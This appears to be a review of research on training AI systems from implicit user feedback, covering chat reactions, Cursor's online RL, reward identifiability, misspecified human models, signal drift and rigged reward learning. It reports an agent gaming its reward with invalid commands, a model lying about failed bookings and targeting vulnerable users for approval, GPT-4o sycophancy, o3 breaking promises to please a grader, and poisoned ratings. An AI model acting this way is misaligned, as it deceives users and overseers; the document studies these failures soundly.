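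$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the request, $y_i$ is token $i$ of the answer, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $o$ is the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely. Under idealised assumptions, this maximises the user's latent reward.

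Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "Yes, water is wet", and complains about the extra words. If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.5 to 0.05, that word's score is −2.3, so the model becomes less likely to add an explanation. If the user instead asks an unrelated question, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing.

The quality of the conversations still mattered. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which selects chats with signs of feedback, and on 14,000 random ones from WildChat:

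| Benchmark | Before training | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard technical questions (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |

The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the technical questions. The method also adapted to individual style preferences within about 50 exchanges, although language models simulated the users. Jin and colleagues ran a human study, which supported their benchmark results, but neither paper measured whether a deployed model served its users better.

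### Accepted, ignored and edited code

Companies that run coding assistants can measure what users do with the results. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on users' responses. In their simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user does not, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

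$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Cursor's model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor releases an updated model, collects responses to it and is ready for the next training step within two hours.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If usage otherwise stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. Unlike a benchmark score, the acceptance rate measures how users responded. But Cursor also trained the model to get its suggestions accepted, and acceptance doesn't show whether the code was correct.

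Designers also have to decide when a suggestion counts as ignored. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source system that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. It would record a rejection even if a programmer spent 12 seconds checking a correct suggestion and then accepted it.

Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, which compare versions on different users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Whether an edit stays is a better measure than whether the user accepts it, because people can accept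 bad code and remove it once they notice the problem. The developers give no margins of error, and the new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users by itself.

Discarding ambiguous examples can also teach a model the wrong behavior. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to avoid the negative reward by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

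Frequent updates of this kind are still unusual. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), coding agents mostly learn from feedback in old logs.

### Missing users and consent

People who leave after one answer are missing from most of this research. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) had to drop about two-thirds of the LMSYS conversations because the user had sent only one message. Some of those users presumably got what they needed, and others gave up.

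The users who respond are not typical of all users. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 2% of them say thanks, while 30% of the other 100 complain. The log then contains 18 thanks and 30 complaints, so someone reading it could conclude that most users are unhappy, when only a tenth are. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their data.

Before training, Jin and colleagues narrowed the data further by keeping only users with enough past conversations and meaningful feedback, which excludes occasional users and those who rarely comment. WildChat includes only people who were willing to share their logs in exchange for free access, so it probably has few conversations about confidential work. When developers pool everyone's reactions, they can also miss minority tastes. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and only 4.9% a casual one.

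WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations, but they may not have realised that a rephrased question could be treated as a complaint and used to train a model. The collection's creators removed names and other personal details, though Shi and colleagues note that researchers could still use the scrambled IP addresses to infer which conversations came from the same person.

Cursor's developers do not mention consent or a way to opt out in either of their posts, though the company may inform users elsewhere. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent whenever models learn from interactions with users.

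Telling users that a model learns from their reactions would also change the signals. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know. Some of that feedback would be deliberate teaching, which works differently from a spontaneous reaction. For example, a user who wants shorter answers in future might complain about a long one that had just solved their problem.

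## When the data cannot settle what the human means

A follow-up question in a chat can signal approval or disapproval, and any behaviour a machine might learn from is ambiguous in the same way. What people do depends both on what they want and on how they act on it or signal it, so both can change without changing the behaviour.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. She would make the same call either way. Watching a hand in which Alice knows Bob's cards would normally settle the question, but only if we assume that she is reasonably good at getting what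 she wants.

### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair $(p,R)$. The reward function $R$ is what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's habits, biases and mistakes, and serves as the feedback model. A pair explains the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

They assume that the learner already knows $\pi$ perfectly, meaning that it can predict what the person would do in every state. Even then, any reward function could be the true one, because for every $R$ there is some planner that turns it into $\pi$. The agent in the corridor could break its tie by staying in the middle cell, but here the learner has nothing left to observe. Three explanations are always available:

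| Explanation | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, with a fitted reward | A reward of 1 for whatever they do in each state, and 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | Nothing: every action has a reward of 0 | Follows the same policy whatever the reward |
| Anti-rational | A reward of −1 for whatever they do, and 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

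Suppose a woman takes the stairs to her office every morning. She may love stairs, she may climb them out of habit without caring either way, or she may hate them and always do what she likes least. All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, but whether a robot would help her by calling the lift depends on which one is true.

A robot can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the data.

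### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists usually deal with such strange explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Any pair that explains the person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three explanations in the table add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible. A realistic explanation needs a planner that also specifies how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

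Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three explanations are nearly as simple as possible, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the realistic explanation is more complicated, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. Even without this conjecture, simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite, because putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

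### Testing modest assumptions about people

People judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these "normative assumptions". They hope that a few simple normative assumptions would let a machine learn the rest from data.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this idea with a neural network that learns the person's planner. They assumed that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption still allows the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wants in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. They built in the second assumption by first training the network to imitate an optimal planner.

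They simulated 12 people moving around small grids. Some were short-sighted or gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged risks. Half of them also made random errors. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would earn if it used the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum:

| What the learner assumed | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
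| The person follows the noisy choice rule | 79.7% |
| The same planning everywhere, with known goals in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| The same planning everywhere, close to optimal | 86.4% |
| The same planning everywhere, and nothing else | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row also predicted behaviour best. On new grids, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 64% for the learner that started from an optimal planner. Accurate predictions therefore do not prove that a learner has learned what the person wants.

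These results support the reply to the theorem, since modest assumptions did better than the standard ones. But the people were simulated, and knowing the goals in 7,000 tasks amounts to a very long calibration. Shah and colleagues also conclude that using a neural network instead of an exact planner lowers performance more than learning the biases raises it. Their results support this for people who make no random errors. An exact planner earned 88% to 99% of the maximum with them, but it averaged only 72% over all 12 people because it did badly with four of the six who made random errors.

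### What breaks the tie

Every method that learns from unlabelled signals adds some assumption of this kind:

| What the method adds | Where it is used | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| A restricted list of tasks | Goals on a grid, digits in a code | The person wants something that is not on the list |
| A physiological fact | Responses to errors have more power in EEG | A person may respond more strongly to correct moves |
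| Random actions are usually wrong | Interaction-grounded learning | The person may like most of the options |
| Some known signals | Reward and punishment buttons, a dislike button | People mix up buttons, or use praise to encourage |
| An external reward | Learning gestures with TICS | The reward may leave out part of what the person wants |
| People are close to optimal | Learning a planner from behaviour | A strong bias may regularly lead people away from their goals |

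A list of tasks breaks the tie because it leaves out certain tasks. If the corridor's list also included, for each cell, a task whose correct moves are exactly those that are wrong for reaching that cell, every record of hums would fit two tasks equally well, with the meanings of high and low hums swapped. No move could then distinguish the two tasks.

The physiological fact also depends on known goals. Researchers could measure how the brain responds to errors only because they knew which events their participants would regard as errors. A system that relies on signal power assumes that a new user resembles those participants.

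Some of these failures are worse than others. If the true task isn't on the list, the learner may settle on a similar one, as the corridor agent did when it chose cell 5 for a person who wanted cell 4. A learner that is wrong about how often random actions succeed can end up with the inverted solution and do the opposite of what the person wants.

### Treating signals as choices

Even a learner that has broken the tie needs a model of how people produce their signals, and that model will be wrong in some way. This is misspecification. For many kinds of feedback, though not all, Jeon and colleagues use the noisy choice rule as this model, and they call such feedback a reward-rational choice:

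$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

Here $c$ is what the person did, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options they had, the grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to robot behaviour, and $r$ is the reward for that behaviour.

The sum over alternatives lets the robot learn from what the person did not do. If somebody says "Do not go into the water", the robot could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, so that reading is less likely. The rule can also cover traces of past behaviour. If a carpet between two doors shows no footprints, people have apparently chosen to walk around it, so the robot should too.

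The robot combines several signals by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each depends only on the reward. Researchers still use this framework. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) expresses six kinds of feedback in this form, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to select feedback for teaching a robot across several environments.

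A designer has to supply $\beta$, the set of options and the grounding function. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot can be wrong about the options when nobody has listed them. They add that a robot with a bad model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### The wrong noise level

Suppose a person prefers picture A to picture B by a reward difference of 1 and has a $\beta$ of 1, so they pick B by mistake 27% of the time. The learner considers two possibilities, that A is better by 1 or that B is better by 1. After one mistaken answer, a learner that assumes the correct $\beta$ puts the odds at 2.7 to 1 in favour of B, while a learner that assumes a $\beta$ of 5 puts them at 148 to 1.

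*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, proves that the probability the learner's model gives to a person's mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. Setting $\beta$ too low mostly makes the learner more cautious, so they recommend guessing low without a good estimate.

A better solution is to estimate $\beta$ for each kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to give demonstrations and comparisons for five known reward functions, and estimated $\beta$ for each one from the other four. The controls for demonstrations were slippery, so people made many errors. Fitting $\beta$ improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

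In simulations, fitting $\beta$ also helped with short-sighted people, although their errors were not random. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. When the bias was strong, all the candidate reward functions explained the person's behaviour about equally well, so no value of $\beta$ could identify the right one.

### The wrong set of options

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that thinks they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses this example to show what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. A robot can make the same mistake with a teacher's silence, by treating it as a choice not to object to a move the teacher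 never saw.

They simulated demonstrations on grids with patches of lava, and measured regret, the reward that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Each row of the table averages 24 cases:

| Options the robot assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and others | Yes | −0.04 |
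| Some of the real ones and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the real ones and others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst nearly 25. In one example of this kind, the person could choose only between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list did not include the worse path, and every alternative on it was shorter and had less lava than the chosen path, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long path through lava.

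Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the person had too many options rather than too few, because the assumed options are then more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. This makes a complete reversal less likely but doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. The robot in the peanut example assumed too many options and still made a mistake.

### The wrong model of the person

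People also make systematic errors that the noisy choice rule leaves out. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate a model of the person has to be. They first proved that in tasks with continuous actions, the inferred reward can be badly wrong however close the model is to the person's real behaviour. Their proof uses an unlikely person, whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the learner's data.

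Their second result excludes such people by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. Roughly, making an option more rewarding should never make a person who already prefers it switch to another. If $\theta^*$ describes the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \leq \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

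The right side measures how far the model $\tilde\pi$ is from the person's real policy $\pi^*$, and $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more strongly on the reward. A better model therefore lowers the bound on the estimate's error. The bound is on the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires a model four times as close by this measure.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people landing a simulated spacecraft. Many crashed before reaching the pad because they did not allow for gravity. As the researchers moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards a copy of these people's behaviour, the estimate of where the participants wanted to land steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the copy combined the behaviour of all ten people, and the analysis assumes that the data can identify the reward, so it offers no protection against ties.

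*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines whether a learner with unlimited data would infer a reward function with exactly the same best policies as the true one. A learner that assumes people are always optimal has no such guarantee if the assumption is wrong in any way. With the noisy choice rule, the guarantee holds as long as people take the best action most often and every other action sometimes. To rank all policies correctly, not just find the best ones, the learner can be wrong only about $\beta$.

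This doesn't contradict the finding that a wrong $\beta$ is harmful. With unlimited data, the learner can compensate for the error by scaling the rewards up or down, but Ghosal and colleagues' learner had only five answers.

Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person halves the value of a reward for every step they have to wait, and is indifferent between a snack one step away and a meal five steps away. The meal is then worth 16 snacks to them, but a learner that assumes a discount of 10% per step infers that it is worth about 1.5. If the learner then plans with the 10% discount, it will choose a snack one step away over a meal 20 steps away, although a meal worth 16 snacks would be more than twice as valuable at that discount. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in the discount factor to do less harm, but their analysis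 only covers exact agreement.

A person's bias, if known, can even help reveal what they want. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a place next to a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their move reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist risks falling in to head for the larger one.

People's biases can also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning these biases assumed a fixed policy, and studies how to infer what a person wants while they are still learning the task.

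### How more data can make a learner confidently wrong

Random errors average out as data accumulate, but errors in the model do not. For two explanations $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and $n$ independent observations $D_n$ of behaviour that really follows the distribution $P$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{P(D_n \mid \theta_1)}{P(D_n \mid \theta_2)} \;\to\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,P_{\theta_2}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,P_{\theta_1})$$

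The learner moves towards whichever explanation makes predictions closer to the person's behaviour, even if both are wrong. Its confidence grows exponentially with $n$.

Suppose the shopper would prefer the cheap peanuts but never notices them. The robot assumes that the shopper sees both packets, that one packet is better by 1, and that $\beta$ is 2. Each purchase of the flashy packet then multiplies the odds that the shopper prefers it by 7.4. After five purchases the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and after ten they are nearly 500 million to 1. Lowering $\beta$ to 1 reduces the odds after five purchases to 148 to 1, but they still favour the wrong packet. Similarly, the virtual dog that mistook its teacher's strategy became 93% sure of a wrong move after two silences.

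A highly confident learner is also less likely to collect the data that could correct it. A robot that chooses questions by how much it expects to learn from them won't ask about peanuts once it is almost certain of the answer.

### What an uncertain learner can do

When the data are ambiguous, a robot can ask the person for more feedback. Jeon and colleagues show how it can choose the kind of feedback it expects to be most informative about the reward. In their experiments, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were better later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best choice also depends on how reliable the person is. Comparisons are more informative when the person makes many errors, because a careless demonstrator has many uninformative paths to choose from. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks for explanations and further demonstrations aimed at what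 it has misunderstood. It models the first and later demonstrations with different noise levels, since people attend to different things in each. However, a robot can learn from an answer only if it knows how to interpret it.

**Keeping several hypotheses about the person.** Suppose the robot allows a 10% chance that the shopper never notices the cheap packet. After five purchases of the flashy one, it still thinks there is a 15% chance that the shopper would prefer the cheap one. After 20 purchases this rises to 37%, because a shopper who saw both packets would probably have bought the cheap one at least once. More data now make the robot less sure of its wrong conclusion that the shopper prefers the flashy packet. This only works if the designer has thought of the right alternative, and a robot that also allowed for very strong preferences would shift less.

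**The robot can test its feedback model on known cases.** It can ask people to pursue a goal that it already knows and compare their behaviour with its predictions. Ghosal and colleagues caution that getting someone to adopt a goal for calibration may be hard. An easier test is to change the situation. If the robot moves the cheap peanuts to eye level and the shopper starts buying them, packaging was not the reason for the earlier choice. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot return to a safe default policy whenever a person does something that is impossible under its model.

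**Deferring to the person.** A robot that is unsure what somebody wants can follow orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot with a perfect model of that person can do better by occasionally disobeying. But a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about will disobey too often. For example, a robot whose model leaves out noise may ignore an order to take the long way round a bedroom at night, because it considers only the length of the route.

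In that case, the robot may do better to obey every order. Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect the problem. A robot that picks the reward function best fitting the person's orders should nearly always obey the first order, so if it would refuse, its model is probably missing something.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the argument against blind obedience implies that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them. If the robot has also misjudged what the person wants, it will override orders that were right. Deferring is therefore safer when the robot's model of the person may be wrong, but the robot must be able to recognise an order. A robot that doesn't know whether "dog" means "stop" or "carry on" can't defer to it, so it needs at least one signal with a fixed meaning, such as an off switch.

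## When the learner or an attacker changes the feedback

Unlike an off switch, whose meaning a designer has fixed, most feedback can change while a machine is learning from it. People change their signals and habits, partly in response to the machine. The machine may also get better feedback by influencing the person than by doing the task well, and outsiders may deliberately send false feedback.

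### Signals that drift

Signals from inside the brain change even when a person does nothing differently. *Metaplasticity and continual learning* describes how neurons' firing shifts over days and weeks even when the task and surroundings stay the same. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how these shifts affect a decoder, using 73 sessions over five years in which a man with implanted electrodes steered a cursor by attempting to move his hand.

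They found two kinds of change. First, the average activity at an electrode can rise or fall, which pushes the cursor steadily in one direction. After one or two weeks, this push was typically 79% as strong as the man's own full effort, enough to make control almost impossible. Software can correct it by subtracting the new average. Second, the activity that goes with each direction can change, which makes the old map from signals to meanings wrong. In one example, an old decoder with corrected averages explained none of the variation in the intended movements, while a newly trained one explained 53%.

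The way people give feedback also changes as they use a system. Some teachers of the virtual dog gave fewer rewards as it improved, and people who typed with X2T adapted their glances to it. A fixed decoder can't adjust to these changes, so many systems keep recalibrating. But outside a calibration session, nobody tells the system what each signal meant, so it often has to train on its own guesses.

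Suppose a person hums at 1 for "correct" and −1 for "wrong", and a robot puts its threshold halfway between, at 0. The person's voice then rises by 0.5 a week. After one week the hums are at 1.5 and −0.5. The robot still labels both accurately, so it can move its threshold to 0.5, which will also separate the next week's hums. If it instead waits three weeks to update, the hums are at 2.5 and 0.5, and it labels both "correct". Training on these labels moves the average "correct" hum to 1.5 and leaves the average "wrong" hum at −1. The new threshold is 0.25, which still puts both hums on the "correct" side, so the robot never recovers.

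Wilson and colleagues found the same advantage for frequent updates when they simulated 60 days of drift. With the first day's decoder, the simulated user eventually needed 9.6 seconds to reach each target, compared with 1.5 seconds when the decoder was retrained on known targets. Retraining on targets guessed from the cursor's path also gave a time of 1.5 seconds if the decoder was updated from session to session, but 7.9 seconds if it was updated in a single step from the first day to the last.

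Frequent updates were not enough for a method that only matched each session's pattern of brain activity to the previous session's. It took about twice as long as retraining on known targets, and the cursor sometimes became uncontrollable. Each match introduced a small error that carried over into the next. Guessing the targets could undo earlier errors because users adapted to the machine. When they saw the cursor going astray, they steered it back, so its path still showed where they wanted to go.

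When the man with the implant tried the methods over one month, guessing the targets worked best overall. The fixed decoder took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 and 3.6 seconds in the last session, on day 28. This partial recovery shows that real drift can reverse.

Guessing is riskier when the user's corrections don't reach the system. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023) describes a system for writing text that uses a language model to correct the decoder's output, then trains the decoder on the corrected sentences. Training too long on each sentence risks fitting the decoder to wrong corrections, so the system has to stop early. If somebody writes an unusual name and the language model replaces it with a common word, the decoder gets a plausible but wrong label. *EDAPT* (Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) starts with a decoder trained on many people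 and keeps adjusting it to the new user by supervised learning, which works best when the labels are right.

### Choosing whom to ask

Drift is unintended, but a machine that learns its goal while it acts can also have a reason to change the feedback. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer as final. A banker can easily earn a reward of 10, while a doctor can earn only 1, so the child has a reason to seek the answer "banker".

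Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants the highest reward asks the mother. The child learns nothing about which career is right, because the choice of parent determined the answer.

To define the problem, let $h$ be the complete record of what the agent did and observed, and $P(R \mid h)$ the probability it then gives to reward function $R$. Under a policy $\pi$, the reward function it learns is, on average,

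$$\bar R_\pi = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

Learning is **riggable** if the agent can change this average through its choice of policy. In the example, asking the mother gives the banker's reward function and asking the father gives the doctor's, so the child's learning is riggable.

Learning is **influenceable** if the agent's actions can affect which reward function it learns, instead of only revealing a fact that was already settled. If the parents always agree, the child gets the same answer from either one and can't influence it. If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the average is the same whichever parent the child asks. The learning is then unriggable but still influenceable, because the child's choice of parent decides the career whenever the parents disagree.

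Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, for a total reward of 9 instead of 1, although asking the father would be better for both a future banker and a future doctor. This happens because the agent judges each plan by the reward function it will have at the end of that plan.

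Even when the average can't change, the agent may be able to reverse what it learns. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is supposed to be a win for its own side. Before the toss, the program can choose to swap the two goals, so that its goal will be a win for its opponent. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is 50% either way, so the learning is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

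An agent may also avoid asking. On a small grid, Armstrong and colleagues gave an agent the same choice between money and a stethoscope, with both parents certain to say "doctor" if asked. Before asking, the agent gave each career a probability of 50%. It went straight for the money without asking and calculated its reward as 4.9, which is half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step. Under the reward function either parent would have given it, it earned −0.1.

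Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what a person would have said under a fixed default policy, whatever the agent actually does. In their grid experiments, the default was to ask the mother, so avoiding her or asking the father no longer changed the goal. This is hard to specify in practice, because a designer has to define "asking" and "parent", and the agent has to predict an answer that it may never hear. They also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which would include most systems that learn from live reactions. The grid experiments show that rigging can be optimal, but not how often a practical system would discover it.

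### Training on users' approval

Language models can quickly learn to manipulate users for better feedback in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

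The model had been safety-trained and mostly behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users' drug use or violence when they approved of this. In the booking conversations, its booking tool always failed, but the users couldn't see that. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. Having mostly sensible users didn't prevent this, because the model could tell the two groups apart from their descriptions. If 2% of users approve only of encouragement and 98% only of honest advice, a model that is honest with everybody gets 98% approval, and one that treats the groups differently gets 100%. A developer who sees approval rise by two percentage points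 has little reason to suspect harm.

Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards:

- Mixing ordinary safety data into the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering could stop the model from lying about the booking, but the model then learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

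Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference between them.

No real people took part. The descriptions of susceptible users also suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, though the researchers report similar targeting when they removed those hints. The experiments are good evidence that training will lead a model to exploit a small group who reward harmful answers, if such a group exists and the model can recognise it. They don't show how many people would reward such answers.

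### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI saw a milder form of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards flattery. Better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may also have contributed. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't separate the effects of the changes,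 so the episode doesn't show that ratings alone would have caused the problem.

The same preference for agreeable answers affected the tests before release. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because users had responded well. Users' approval was therefore part of both the model's training and the tests meant to check it. OpenAI later said problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests look good.

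### Learning to please the grader

A model can also learn to seek high scores from its grader, the process that evaluates it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell the two apart.

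The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows whose preference they follow. Changing only the grader's preference would not be enough, because a model that tries to help its users might assume that the users share the grader's preference.

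They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
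|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mainly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In tests of harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, the grader's influence on the model's choices also grew during training. Those choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that this model hadn't fully learned to put users first. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests, and it followed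 the grader much more than the original did. On one coding preference, it shifted towards the grader's choice by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The method also needed a lot of adjustment, so a failure to find an effect in a new model may only mean that the model did not absorb the documents. The o3 versions in the promise test did not alter any feedback, but the study is evidence that ordinary training can produce a model that would have a motive to alter it.

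### False ratings from outsiders

Companies that train on ratings from the public let strangers contribute to the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who, like any other user, can only write prompts and rate the answers. They built training data containing such ratings and trained open models with about 7 billion parameters on it.

After an attacker poisoned 200 of 2,000 training examples, a model chose a false statement about an invented animal on as many as 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the attack.

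Adding honest ratings didn't dilute the effect much. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, probably because they all changed the model in the same direction while the ordinary ratings were about other things.

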